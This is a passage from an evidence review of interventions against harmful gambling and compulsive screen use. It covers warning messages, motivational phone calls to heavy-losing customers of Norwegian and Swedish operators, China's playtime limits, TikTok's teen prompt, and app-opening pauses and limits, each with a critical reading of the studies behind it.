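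The pop-up in this trial may also have backfired for some people. In the pop-up group, those with more severe gambling problems bet more than expected from the control group's pattern. But the effect appeared in only one of six tests, and again only among people who bet some but not all of their money. The researchers do not consider the evidence strong.

### Ratings, urges and intentions

Experiments with real stakes need large samples because the effects of wording are small. Researchers who want to compare many messages therefore usually ask people to rate them.

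Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *99% of Gamblers Lose in the Long Run*, had 4,025 British online gamblers rate ten warnings about losing money. The study measured opinions and intentions, not actual gambling. The message in the title, adapted from a gambling executive's evidence to a parliamentary committee, did best overall. It averaged 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 for "This message makes me want to gamble less". "Odds are: they win", which a local authority in England uses, scored lowest, at 4.3. Changing it to "Odds are: you lose" raised the score to 5.0, closing most of the gap with the best message.

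To check for a possible backfire, the study also asked whether each message "challenges me to try to win at gambling". The average answer was below the neutral point of 4 for all ten messages, but people with more severe gambling problems agreed more strongly. For eight of the messages, they were also more likely to say the message made them want to gamble less. They may feel both reactions, or they may agree more readily with statements in general. Ratings can't show which reaction would affect their next bet.

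Positive emotional messages stress the benefits of not gambling, as in the Australian example "Imagine what you could be buying instead". In *Positive Emotional Harm Prevention (Safer) Gambling Messages*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2026) had 4,204 gamblers rate ten of these messages. This study also measured opinions and intentions, not behaviour. Two new messages about relationships and happiness scored best. But when people commented in their own words, only one message drew reactions that were positive on balance. It told people "You're stronger than you think" and encouraged them to talk to somebody that day. Some people found the messages' tone judgmental or felt they were meant to induce guilt.

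Urges are a step closer to behaviour than opinions about a message are. In *Not always as advertised*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues asked 2,741 gamblers six questions about their urge to gamble before and after showing them a 30-second television advert. They randomly assigned each person to one of five kinds of advert, with three examples of each kind. The table shows the estimated average urge, on a scale from 0 to 36, among people who reported any urge.

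| Advert | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, coffee or wood preservative (control) | 7.0 | 5.8 | −1.2 |
| Charity: "stigma reduction" | 6.7 | 4.6 | −2.1 |
| Charity: "bet regret" | 7.2 | 5.5 | −1.7 |
| Gambling companies: safer gambling | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Gambling companies: free bets and similar offers | 7.3 | 9.4 | +2.1 |

The gambling companies' safer gambling adverts did significantly worse than the control adverts on urges to gamble. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase in urges relative to the control group, but urges did not rise in absolute terms after the safer gambling adverts. The difference arose because urges fell after an advert for furniture. One plausible reason is that the safer gambling adverts use the companies' usual branding and colours, which may remind people of gambling whatever the wording.

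The charity GambleAware made the other two kinds. "Bet regret", a comic campaign with wrestlers, did no better than the control adverts. The stigma-reduction adverts, in which people describe how gambling harmed them, lowered urges significantly more. They differ from the comic ones in much more than wording, so the result can't be attributed to their treatment of stigma. Participants also knew the study was about how they felt about gambling before and after a video, which may have influenced their answers.

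Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025), in *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, a study for the Behavioural Insights Team, mainly measured intentions. In August 2025, 4,532 gamblers in the United Kingdom visited a mock gambling site where they could stake up to £100 of imaginary money. A control group saw no message. The others saw one of three:

- plain information about safety tools, adapted from a real company's website
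- a "normalising" message, which used a rollercoaster analogy to present such tools as something for everyone
- the normalising message with a prompt to reflect on one's own gambling

Participants then rated how likely they were to take six protective actions in the next three months, such as setting a spending limit. The average likelihood was significantly higher with the normalising messages (about 24.5%) than without a message (21.1%). But the normalising messages were not significantly more effective than plain information, and the reflection prompt did not significantly increase intentions further.

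The increase came mostly from people who showed no sign of a gambling problem. Among them, the average rose from 13.4% without a message to 20.6% with the normalising message and 18.5% with the added prompt. Among people at some risk, the average was 32.7% without a message, 32.4% with the normalising message and 35.4% with the prompt, and none of these differences was significant. At-risk people already had stronger intentions, so a short message may have less room to strengthen them.

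The largest effect was on behaviour at the mock site. The published counts imply that about 8% of the control group left without choosing a game, compared with 14% to 17% of people who saw a message. However, these visitors had come to complete a survey, not to gamble, and had no chance of winning anything. Among people who chose a game, the messages made no significant difference to the amount staked.

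### Reported backfires among women and students

Newall and colleagues cite two other experiments, one by Mizerski and colleagues on students and one by Armstrong and colleagues, as evidence that messages can backfire "if delivered to the wrong part of the population". That phrase describes an effect in particular groups, not in gamblers generally, and does not show whether the researchers predicted the effects or found them when they divided up their samples afterwards. This matters because, if researchers compare enough groups, some will probably show an increase by chance.

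The trade-press report *Anti-Gambling Warnings Have Unintended Effect* (GGB News) describes an experiment Tess Armstrong ran at Central Queensland University. About 200 volunteers played simulated gambling machines with preset wins and losses. Pop-ups told them they had sped up and were now playing about as fast as problem gamblers. Some women then bet faster or staked more, while men slowed down and older people made smaller bets.

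The report gives no figures for these changes and does not compare the women with women who saw no message. In any group of gamblers, some people speed up during a session, with or without a warning. The messages varied in type (informative, self-monitoring or self-evaluative) and tone (positive, challenging or negative). If each volunteer saw only one of the nine combinations, each combination would have reached about 22 people, perhaps half of them women. The report does not mention whether the researchers had planned to compare the sexes. According to the report, they wanted more research before drawing conclusions.

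Neither the Queensland account nor the citation of Mizerski and colleagues is a sound basis for assuming that warnings backfire with women or students. A real difference between women and men is still possible, and the message was provocative. It was more accusing than the Danish high-activity warning, which told people only that a habit might be starting.

Warnings can also backfire without annoying anyone, when people use the information in harmful ways. Newall and colleagues give two examples from research on alcohol. Labels that state how much alcohol a container holds could help teenage binge drinkers find the cheapest way to get drunk. A "low alcohol" label may encourage people to drink so much more that they take in more alcohol overall.

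### Measuring reactance

Only one of the main gambling trials, set in a replica bar in Quebec, was designed to measure reactance, and its results have not yet been published. The closest published measure comes from Bokobza and colleagues, who showed participants their message again at the end and asked what they thought of it.

| | Plain information | Normalising | Normalising with reflection prompt |
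|---|---|---|---|
| Found it supportive | 69.4% | 61.9% | 59.9% |
| Found it patronising | 17.4% | 20.6% | 22.9% |
| Found it irritating | 12.2% | 15.2% | 14.4% |
| Recalled seeing a safer gambling message | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Clicked "Explore tools" | 9.6% | 7.8% | 10.4% |

The message that the most people found patronising, a normalising message with a prompt, was also the best remembered and drew the most clicks. The trial's headline result overstates this message's advantage over plain information because it counts clicks on any button, and both normalising messages had a second button, "Other options", that the plain one lacked. The prompt did significantly increase clicks compared with the normalising message without it, which had the same two buttons.

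These ratings cover only part of reactance. "Irritating" is close to the anger component, but participants weren't asked whether the message seemed to threaten their freedom or what hostile thoughts it provoked. The published results also don't show whether the people who felt patronised were the ones who clicked, so the prompt may have annoyed some people and helped others.

Health research has tested controlling language more directly. In Dillard and Shen's experiments with appeals about flossing and drinking, forceful wording made people feel that their freedom was threatened, and that feeling was associated with anger and unfavourable thoughts. Such a reaction doesn't always lead people to reject the advice, as the trial of videos about sugar showed.

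The first reactions seen in these experiments probably carry over to gambling. There is no obvious reason for "you must stop" to feel less controlling on a betting site than in a leaflet, and it may well feel more so. People in a health experiment have agreed to read or watch something, whereas a pop-up interrupts a game the gambler chose to play and comes from a company that profits if they continue. The effect on behaviour is much less certain, because these health experiments mostly measure attitudes and intentions. An irritated gambler might bet more, close the site or forget the warning by the next spin.

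Repetition may matter as well. Newall and colleagues argue that frequently repeating an identical message can provoke reactance, and suggest that this partly explains why the slogan "drink responsibly" backfired in an alcohol experiment. This is a hypothesis, and there are other possible causes, including the blame that the slogan implies. The 2025 rating study offers weak evidence that repetition matters. As people worked through its ten warnings, later messages seemed slightly more like a challenge and made them slightly less keen to cut down. The shifts were about a tenth of a point or less on the seven-point scales.

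### Blame and stigma

The slogan "Gamble responsibly" implies that people who get into trouble have behaved irresponsibly. Newall and colleagues warn that this could add to those people's shame and make them less likely to seek help. As of 2023, they knew of no research on whether the slogan affected help-seeking or gambling. Any harm also depends on people reading it, and in an eye-tracking study they describe, regular sports bettors rarely took in such messages.

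Professionals also worry about messages that blame gamblers. *How do academics, regulators, and treatment providers think that safer gambling messages* (2022) reports on focus groups with 21 of them. One regulator recalled an Australian campaign suggesting that gamblers' children would have to eat cereal for dinner, and said its main effect in testing was to make people avoid the message. A treatment provider said that negative emotions are a main reason people relapse. The groups concluded that messages should avoid stigma and arouse only positive emotions, but that any message may be too weak to change behaviour.

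The case against messages that provoke negative emotion is less settled than this agreement suggests. The same paper cites an experiment by Munoz and colleagues in which strong warnings had more effect on heavily involved gamblers than on others. Newall and colleagues had planned to ask people whether they agreed that "This message makes me feel bad", and to count agreement against the message. They dropped the question after someone with experience of gambling harm pointed out that feeling bad for a moment can lead a person to seek help, and instead asked whether people disliked the message.

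Stigma may also be hard to reduce with a few sentences. In the trial by Bokobza and colleagues, more than half of the participants thought that people harmed by gambling are responsible for their situation, and more than half would feel ashamed if it happened to them. None of the messages changed these views, including the two designed to reduce stigma. Participants spent about four minutes on the whole survey, so this result doesn't rule out a slower effect from a long campaign.

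### What people prefer and what changes their behaviour

Gamblers want much the same tone as the professionals do. Gainsbury, Abarbanel and colleagues (2018), in *Strategies to customize responsible gambling messages*, held online focus groups with 39 gamblers: young adults, people aged 60 or over, weekly gamblers, and players of poker or other games involving skill. All four groups wanted positive, non-judgmental language, but they differed on content. The older people preferred messages about setting limits, the young adults and weekly gamblers responded to messages about their own play, and the skill players were interested in the odds and their results over time.

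There is little evidence that following these preferences reduces gambling. Rockloff and colleagues tested nine positive emotional messages in a 2024 study and found no significant difference from control messages in how much people reported spending over eight weeks. Newall and colleagues fairly point out that people report their spending inaccurately, which could hide a small benefit, but positive wording still has no demonstrated effect on spending.

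People can also like a message without acting on it. Participants in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial found plain information the most supportive and the easiest to understand, but they remembered it least. In the laboratory, people remembered self-appraisal questions better than facts, but the questions did not clearly reduce their gambling. Newall and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing tobacco research in which smokers' judgements of how well a warning would work predicted how well it did work. Nobody has shown that this holds for gambling messages. The results for "Take time to think" are a reason for caution, because players took almost no extra time even though its wording fits its purpose better than the older slogan's.

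Specific advice may be more useful than a pleasant tone. Newall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which Hing and colleagues advised frequent users of gambling machines to adopt habits such as setting aside a fixed amount to spend, taking regular breaks and keeping a household budget. People who followed the advice spent less and suffered less harm. Their determination to cut down could explain part of this benefit, because the researchers randomly assigned the advice but could not assign who followed it. Unlike most tests of wording, the trial measured spending and harm as well as reactions to the advice.

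When two messages work equally well, it still makes sense to choose the one people prefer, to avoid offending them needlessly. Choosing the other may do little harm, however. In the trial by Bokobza and colleagues, about half of the participants in every group considered the gambling site trustworthy, including the group whose message was most often called patronising.

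## Phone calls and letters to people losing heavily

A caller, unlike a slogan, can tell customers how much they have lost and respond to what they say about it. In 2017, researchers at Stockholm University tested such calls, and letters with similar content, on the Norsk Tipping customers who had lost the most. The calls had a larger and longer-lasting effect than any pop-up or slogan has shown in tests on real customers.

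In *Reaching Out to Big Losers*, Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020) randomly selected 3,009 people from the 10,000 customers who had lost the most in the previous year (the top 0.5%). They sorted these people into 1,003 triplets matched on sex, age (within five years) and net losses (within 10%). They then randomly assigned one member of each triplet to get a call, one to get a letter and one to get no contact. These customers had lost an average of 88,197 kroner (roughly €9,000) in 2016.

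The main outcome was theoretical loss. The 12-week results in the table come from Jonsson's doctoral thesis, *Preventing problem gambling* (2019), and the 12-month results come from a follow-up by Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (2020).

| Group | People assigned | Call completed or letter delivered | Change over 12 weeks | Change over 12 months |
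|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 1,003 | 633 | −29% | −30% |
| Letter | 1,003 | 964 | −15% | −13% |
| No contact | 1,003 | – | −3% | −7% |

Some of each fall is probably regression to the mean, which subtracting the no-contact group's fall from those of the call and letter groups corrects for. The difference for the call was then 26 percentage points at 12 weeks and 23 over the year. For the letter, it halved from 12 points to 6.

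The same subtraction applies to the published effect sizes. The follow-up gives 0.44 for the call, but this is the change within the called group from before the call to after it. The same figure was 0.11 for the group with no contact, so the call's own effect is about 0.33.

### Counting the people who didn't answer

More than a third of the people assigned to a call never had one. The 12-month percentages leave these people out because the analysis was per-protocol, meaning it included only people who received what the researchers had assigned to them. Jonsson and colleagues kept a triplet only if one member had taken the call and another member's letter had arrived, which left 596 of the 1,003 triplets.

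Dropping whole triplets keeps the groups equal in size and matched on age, sex and losses, but it doesn't restore a fair comparison. Everyone left in the call group had picked up the phone and agreed to talk, while the other two groups still included people who would have ignored the call or hung up.

An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by counting all 1,003 people in each group, whether or not the company reached them. In that analysis, the call and the letter still reduced theoretical loss significantly more than no contact did (p < 0.001 for each). The call's benefit is therefore real, but 30% overestimates the average fall in theoretical loss when a company tries to phone people. If the people it failed to reach changed only as much as the group with no contact, the average fall among everyone assigned to a call would be about 22%.

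The evidence that a call works better than a letter is weaker. The researchers report a significant difference between the two only in the per-protocol analysis, and people's willingness to talk could explain part of that difference.

### What the caller does

The callers were Norsk Tipping employees trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling style that uses open questions to help people put their own reasons for changing into words. Svenska Spel, Sweden's state-owned gambling company, makes similar calls. The two companies' descriptions give roughly this sequence:

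1. The caller explains the reason for the call and asks permission to continue. Norsk Tipping's staff told customers that they were among those who had lost the most, then asked, "Do you have time to talk?"
2. The caller asks customers to guess how much they lost over the past year, and whether they want to hear the real figure.
3. If they do, the caller gives the figure, asks what they make of it and listens. The caller picks up on any "change talk", meaning remarks in favour of gambling less.
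4. If customers object that their gambling isn't a problem, the caller doesn't argue. Counsellors call this "rolling with resistance".
5. If customers want to change something, the caller offers a lower limit, a break or self-exclusion, and can help to set it up during the call.
6. The caller asks about their plans and sums up what they have agreed.

If someone says that gambling is their only hobby, for instance, a caller might reply that it clearly matters to them and ask how much they would like it to cost. In another example, from Jonsson's *New research*, an article for Norsk Tipping, the caller tells a customer that they lost 75,000 kroner last year and asks whether they plan to set aside the same amount for next year. Customers almost always say no, and most who say no are then willing to lower their loss limit. According to Jonsson, customers typically guessed their losses at between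 20% and 60% of the real figure.

The calls lasted from one to 45 minutes, with an average of six. Some customers also had a follow-up contact. Auer and Griffiths (2022) reported in *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* that this helped only those who had said in the first call that they were interested in one.

The theory suggests that asking permission and leaving the decision to the customer should arouse less reactance than giving an instruction. However, the trial did not measure reactance, and no group received a blunter call for comparison.

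The letter matched the content of the call as closely as possible. It explained why the company was writing, gave the person's own figures, included questions meant to prompt reflection and described the available tools. The researchers could not tell who had read it.

Customers' reactions varied with what they played. Callers rated 58% of those who mainly played casino games as ready to act by the end of the conversation, but only 26% of those who mainly played the lottery. Jonsson and colleagues found that the call reduced casino players' theoretical loss more than the letter did, but they found no difference among lottery players. They suggest that a letter might be enough for lottery players, though this is tentative because the analysis covered only 258 of them and used the per-protocol sample.

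### A Swedish comparison without random assignment

Svenska Spel phoned customers of its sports-betting and online casino business who had lost more than about €9,000 in a year, or about €900 in a month if they were under 25. Customers of any age could also qualify if a self-test indicated a gambling problem. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,420 people who completed a call between September 2019 and April 2020 with 1,504 who answered none of three calls.

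| Over the next four weeks | Reached | Not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Set a first or lower limit | 10% | 5% |
| Excluded themselves from gambling | 11% | 8% |
| Did not gamble with the company | 18% | 15% |
| Average weekly theoretical loss, before and after | 2,770 to 2,064 kronor | 2,322 to 1,879 kronor |

The differences in limits and self-exclusion remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, recent losses and type of gambling. The difference in the share who stopped gambling was not significant.

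Theoretical loss fell by about 25% among the people reached and 19% among the others. The researchers report a significant association between the call and reduced losses, but they did not adjust that test for other differences between the groups. The people reached had been losing more beforehand, so their losses would likely have fallen somewhat more even without a call.

People who answer the phone may also differ from those who don't in ways that the company's records don't show. Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues (2020), in *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator*, point out that money problems can lead people to change numbers or use prepaid phones. Someone in debt may also avoid unknown callers. If the people who were hardest to reach were in the most trouble, they might have cut back less whether or not they got a call,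 which would make the calls look more effective than they were. But some people may have been hard to reach because they were busy and already losing interest in gambling, which would make the calls look less effective than they were.

The handling of refusals creates a clearer bias. Another 241 people, about one in seven of those who answered, did not want to talk, and the study left them out. The comparison group must include many people who would also have refused, so the study compares people who accepted a conversation with a mixture of people who would and wouldn't have.

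When staff gave advice about self-exclusion during a call, 16% of customers later excluded themselves, compared with 6% after other calls. Staff raised the subject with people who already seemed willing, so the difference doesn't show that the advice worked.

Hakansson and colleagues argue that random assignment would have meant withholding a call from people who needed one. The objection has some merit, but Svenska Spel had only two or three employees making these calls and aimed to reach as many heavy losers as it could. When a company can't call everyone, choosing people at random is at least as fair as any other method, and it produces a proper comparison group.

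Later results from Norway are hard to interpret because they lack such a group. Landauer reviews a 2026 study in which Jonsson and colleagues examined 4,752 Norsk Tipping customers whom the company contacted between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 57% completed a call, and nearly 44% of customers lowered their loss limit during it. Gambling fell over the next 12 weeks. Some of the largest falls were among new customers with high losses and customers whom the company's software had recently classified as high-risk. Customers who had long been classified as high-risk changed least.

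Calling early may therefore work better. But a recent burst of gambling is also more likely to subside on its own than a habit that has lasted several years.

### How people felt about being called

Science Norway's *Gamblers played and lost less after gaming company contacted them* quotes Jonsson as saying he had expected more customers to be angry. A Norsk Tipping adviser told the site that some were shocked by their losses, but many were relieved to have the facts in the open.

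*Responsible gambling through a motivational telephone intervention to high-risk gamblers* (Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of Svenska Spel's customers about ten days after a call. Of the 197 people analysed, 80% described a mainly favourable experience and 88% felt that the company cared about them, while 13% were annoyed or angry. Thirty-seven percent thought the call had reduced their gambling, and 7% thought it had increased it.

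These answers are encouraging, but they come from only some of the 900 customers the researchers invited. Anyone who resented the call had little reason to answer more questions from the same company, even for a gift card worth about €9. People who had refused to talk were not in the survey. Svenska Spel also helped fund the work, employed three of the four authors and financially supported the fourth's professorship.

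The survey also covered gambling with other companies, which a single company's records can't show. After the call, 40% of respondents gambled with another company, but most of them had used that company before, and only 7% tried a new one. Trying a new company was more common among people whom the call had annoyed (15%, compared with 5% of the rest), but 15% of that group is only about four people. The survey gives no sign that calls drive many customers to competitors, although the people most likely to leave may also be the least likely to respond.

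### Emails and calls in the Netherlands

Between November 2021 and March 2022, the Dutch lottery company Nederlandse Loterij contacted 2,576 online customers whose play suggested a gambling problem, 1,876 by email and 700 by phone. Auer and Griffiths tried to match each of them with uncontacted customers of the same sex and similar age who had deposited and staked similar amounts over the previous 30 days, but found matches for only 62%. The customers they dropped were mostly heavier spenders, because the company had contacted nearly everyone who spent that much.

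Over the next 30 days, deposits fell more, or rose less, than the matched group's average for 62% of the people who had received an email and 66% of those who had received a call. Auer and Griffiths compared these shares with 50%. As in their Norwegian study of limit reminders, that benchmark is too low, because a few heavy spenders pull up the matched group's average, and more than half of people would compare favourably with it even if the contact had no effect.

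The results for gambling days fit this explanation. Nobody can gamble on more than 30 days out of 30, so a few people can't distort that measure nearly as much. The shares for gambling days were close to half, at 49% after an email and 55% after a call. The contact could instead have led people to bet less without playing on fewer days, but the study can't show that it did.

The paper concludes that emails seem as effective as calls. Its data don't support this, because the company chose whom to phone, and the people it phoned had been spending considerably more than those it emailed.

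### Which part of the call matters

The Norwegian call differed from an ordinary pop-up in several ways at once. It went only to people who were losing heavily, it included their own figures, and it came from a person who listened and replied. It also usually came when they weren't playing, and they learned from it that the company had noticed how much they were losing.

Everyone in the trial was a heavy loser, so heavy losses can't explain why the call group cut back more than the other two groups. They may partly explain why results elsewhere were weaker, because people who lose €9,000 a year have more room and more reason to cut back. But heavy losses don't guarantee a response, since messages to the most active quarter of players in the Danish trials had no clear effect. Nobody has randomly assigned lighter gamblers to the same call.

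The call and the letter both contained personal figures, so the figures can't explain the difference in their effects. Comparing the letter with no contact tests the figures only together with the questions, the advice and the news that the company was paying attention. *A Meta-analysis of Brief Personalized Feedback Interventions for Problematic Gambling* (2019) pooled 16 interventions built around such figures, often combined with normative feedback, and found an average effect of 0.20. In Norsk Tipping's own experiment with forced breaks, adding the day's figures made no detectable difference. Figures alone probably have a modest effect at best.

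Comparing the call with the letter comes closest to isolating the effect of human contact, but the call added both a voice and a two-way conversation. The trial didn't test a recorded message or a text chat, which would have separated the two, so it can't show how much of the effect would remain in a written exchange with a person or an AI assistant. According to Auer and Griffiths, the meta-analysis found that in-person feedback was less effective without motivational interviewing. That suggests how someone conducts the conversation matters more than simply having one, although the evidence comes from comparisons between different studies.

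A caller can also help a customer lower a limit during the call, and people in the call group lowered their loss limits significantly more often over the following year than people in either of the other groups. In the British bank trial, customers had to contact the bank themselves, and hardly any did. A lower limit keeps restricting losses after the customer has forgotten the conversation, which could explain why the call's advantage lasted while the letter's shrank. To test this, researchers would need to compare otherwise identical calls with and without an offer to change the limit.

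The trial can't isolate the effect of contacting people outside play, because both the call and the letter did so and no group got the same content during a session. The bank's messages also reached people outside play but had no clear effect, so this timing is not enough by itself.

The trial also did not separate the effect of feeling watched from the other effects of being contacted. Both the call and the letter showed people that Norsk Tipping tracked their losses and had singled them out. Some may have spent less for that reason, and others may have moved their gambling to a site where nobody would phone them, although the company has almost 80% of Norway's regulated market.

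A new randomized trial in Norway will test calls again, this time with high-risk customers of the horse-betting company Norsk Rikstoto. According to MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, the researchers plan to assign nine customers a week to a call and six to a control group, and to follow their gambling for 180 days. The University of Bergen's *Effects of Proactive Call to Customers of Norsk Rikstoto* lists a target of 195 people and a completion date of 31 December 2026. A trial of that size can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.4 or more, and the first trial implies an effect of 0.33 even for people who took the call.

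## Break prompts and time limits in video games and phone apps

Norsk Tipping could identify and phone the customers who had lost the most, whereas games and phone apps mostly base their interventions on time spent. Many consoles and games show reminders to take a break after long play. A brief search of medical papers and preprints found no trial of whether these reminders shorten play, so any view on whether they work has to rest on evidence from other products or from much stricter rules.

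### China's limits on playing time

From November 2019, online game companies in mainland China had to stop players under 18 after 90 minutes a day (three hours on public holidays) and lock them out between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared the 11 weeks before the rule with the 11 weeks after. The data came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and record how long people play. The records covered about 7 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion player profiles.

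Researchers don't agree on how much play counts as heavy. Zendle and colleagues defined it as more than four hours a day on six days of the week, partly because clinicians have suggested that playing more than four hours a day may be a sign of disordered play. In an average week, 0.77% of profiles played heavily before the rule and 0.88% after it. Average playing time also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week.

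Heavy play rose by more over the same weeks in several countries without the rule, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden, so the rise in China doesn't mean that the rule backfired. The odds of heavy play in China were 1.14 times as high as before, and the researchers had decided in advance that only a doubling would matter in practice.

The study's main weakness is that Unity's data don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in Unity's data, and the rule had stopped every one of them, the share of profiles playing heavily would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%. That drop is less than half the size of the rise that occurred. Even if minors had made up twice that share of heavy players, stopping them all would have lowered the figure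 by only 0.1 percentage points, which ordinary changes in adult play could have hidden. The definition of heavy play also leaves out many of the children the rule targeted. A 14-year-old who went from three hours a day to 90 minutes would not count as a heavy player in either period.

Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a fall among minors, but think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. This is plausible because each company had to check its own players' ages, which is hard for the small developers who make most of the games in Unity's data. Children could also borrow an adult's account. New installations fell slightly after the rule, so there is no sign that children opened extra accounts, but borrowing a parent's account wouldn't have increased installations. The seven billion hours of data don't show who was playing, so they can't confirm that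 the policy failed.

In September 2021, the government tightened the rule to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Zendle and colleagues repeated their comparison around that date. Heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59% of profiles, and average play from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week. The new limit should have ended heavy play among minors, so given these increases, the rule probably did not greatly reduce total play on these games. For the same reason as before, the data do not show how children's play changed.

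### TikTok's one-hour prompt

Since March 2023, TikTok has set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, after which a prompt appears. Texas Public Radio (2024) reported that the company's own test became public in October 2024, when faulty redactions left parts of a Kentucky state lawsuit readable. According to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), teenagers spent about 108.5 minutes a day on the app before the prompt and 107 with it, a fall of 1.4%.

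The complaint alleges that TikTok never expected the feature to do much more. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the company judged the feature by three measures, none of which was a reduction in screen time. The first was whether press coverage of the feature made people trust TikTok more. The company had allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day.

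Kentucky's lawyers chose which documents to quote, and the news reports give no sample size or margin of error for the test, but the 1.5-minute figure is TikTok's own. The message after 1,000 slot games reached too few people, but that can't explain the small effect here. Average use was close to two hours a day, so a prompt at one hour must have reached many teenagers. It more likely had little effect because it was easy to ignore. The complaint says users can easily bypass or disable the limit, according to Shepparton News' *TikTok aware of risks to teens, court document alleges*.

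### A pause before the app opens

The app one sec interrupts people before they start using another app. Users choose which apps it covers. When they tap one, such as Instagram, a breathing exercise fills the screen, for six seconds by default. The screen then shows how often they have been using Instagram and lets them either continue or decide not to open it.

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 people for six weeks. Participants gave up on 36% of their attempts to open an app. They also made fewer attempts over time, 37% fewer than in the first week according to one sec's blog. Based on these two figures, people would open apps about 40 times for every 100 times before, because they would make 63 attempts and complete 64% of them. That is close to the 57% reduction in "app usage" that one sec advertises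 on its research page. But TIME explains that the 57% refers to how often people open apps, not how long they use them, and someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer each time.

The fall in attempts is also measured against the same people's first week. People tend to install an app like this when their phone use is bothering them most, so some of the fall could have happened anyway. Riedel developed one sec and Grüning is its lead scientist, so both have a commercial interest in the app.

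*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 study, the option to give up opening the app reduced use more than any other part of the intervention. By contrast, a logout button in Norsk Tipping's 90-second breaks kept people away for only about 9 seconds longer. A person who hasn't opened Instagram yet may find it easier to stop than one in the middle of a game.

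Haliburton and colleagues studied one sec over a longer period, analysing 1.3 million interrupted app openings by 1,039 existing users. These users had been using one sec for 13 weeks on average and saw roughly 14 pauses a day. They abandoned 33% of their attempts to open an app. Both the number of attempts and the share abandoned fell over time, most steeply at the start.

Habituation could explain the falling share. One user wrote that the wait had become "just something that I have to do to get into Instagram". The researchers prefer a more favourable explanation, that people stopped opening apps absent-mindedly and the remaining attempts were deliberate. Several users described this, and it also fits the fall in attempts, which habituation would not explain. Both could be happening, even in the same person. But the sample is biased towards the favourable explanation, because the researchers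 recruited through a banner inside one sec, so people who had already deleted it never saw the banner.

About a quarter of users had at least one gap of two days or more with no recorded pauses. When they came back, they tried to open their apps very often at first, then less often within hours. This suggests that the old habit returns quickly without the pauses, although one sec did not record what people did during the gaps.

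The best evidence that a pause can reduce use comes from the trial with 269 Danish teenagers. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* describes it as a randomised experiment that added a decision point when users opened an app. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority reports that the pauses significantly reduced social media use over the six weeks, especially during school hours, and gave participants more time for sleep. The teenagers did not feel that they were missing out or that the apps had become worse to use.

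### Limits people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested limits on a larger scale. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts and had them install Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits for each app on their phone, which took effect the next day. In a survey, the researchers asked this group what limits they would like and encouraged them to set those limits, but did not require it.

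When someone reached a limit, Phone Dashboard closed the app. The study had also randomly split the group into five equal subgroups. One could extend the limit immediately, three had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes respectively for more time, and one could not extend it at all.

Of the people offered time limits, 89% at some point set one tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. Over 12 weeks, they spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less than the comparison group on the six apps of interest (Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers). In the last week, the difference was still 19 minutes a day.

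The reduction was much smaller than people had planned. Sticking to their limits would have cut their usual phone use by about 53 minutes a day, but many asked for extra time. People also spent 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps, which leaves a net reduction of about 10 minutes, and they reported a further 4 minutes of social media and browsing on other devices.

The limits were fairly effective at reducing Facebook use but did little to reduce total screen time. People with limits reported less compulsive phone use, such as staying on longer than they had intended. Their overall wellbeing was only 0.04 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

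The same experiment tested a much stronger inducement by paying another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. In the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. A period of lower use apparently weakened the habit. By contrast, most of the effect of Norway's longer gambling breaks disappeared once the breaks went back to 90 seconds.

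A newer and much smaller trial tested reminders that appear during use. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026) randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to either an app called Wellspent or no intervention. Wellspent users picked the apps they found problematic and decided how long they could scroll, for example ten minutes, before a full-screen reminder appeared. They also chose the reminder's tone and an activity to do instead. They could always dismiss the reminder and carry on.

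In the Wellspent group, daily time on each person's most problematic app fell by about 29 minutes relative to the comparison group. The estimate comes from the 45 people who supplied their screen time. The Wellspent group started out higher, at 77 minutes a day against 59, so some of its fall may be regression to the mean. Regression can't explain all of it, because the group also finished lower, at 46 minutes against 63. The main outcome, a questionnaire on problematic social media use, did not improve significantly. One of the paper's six authors co-founded the company behind the app, and another worked there during the trial.

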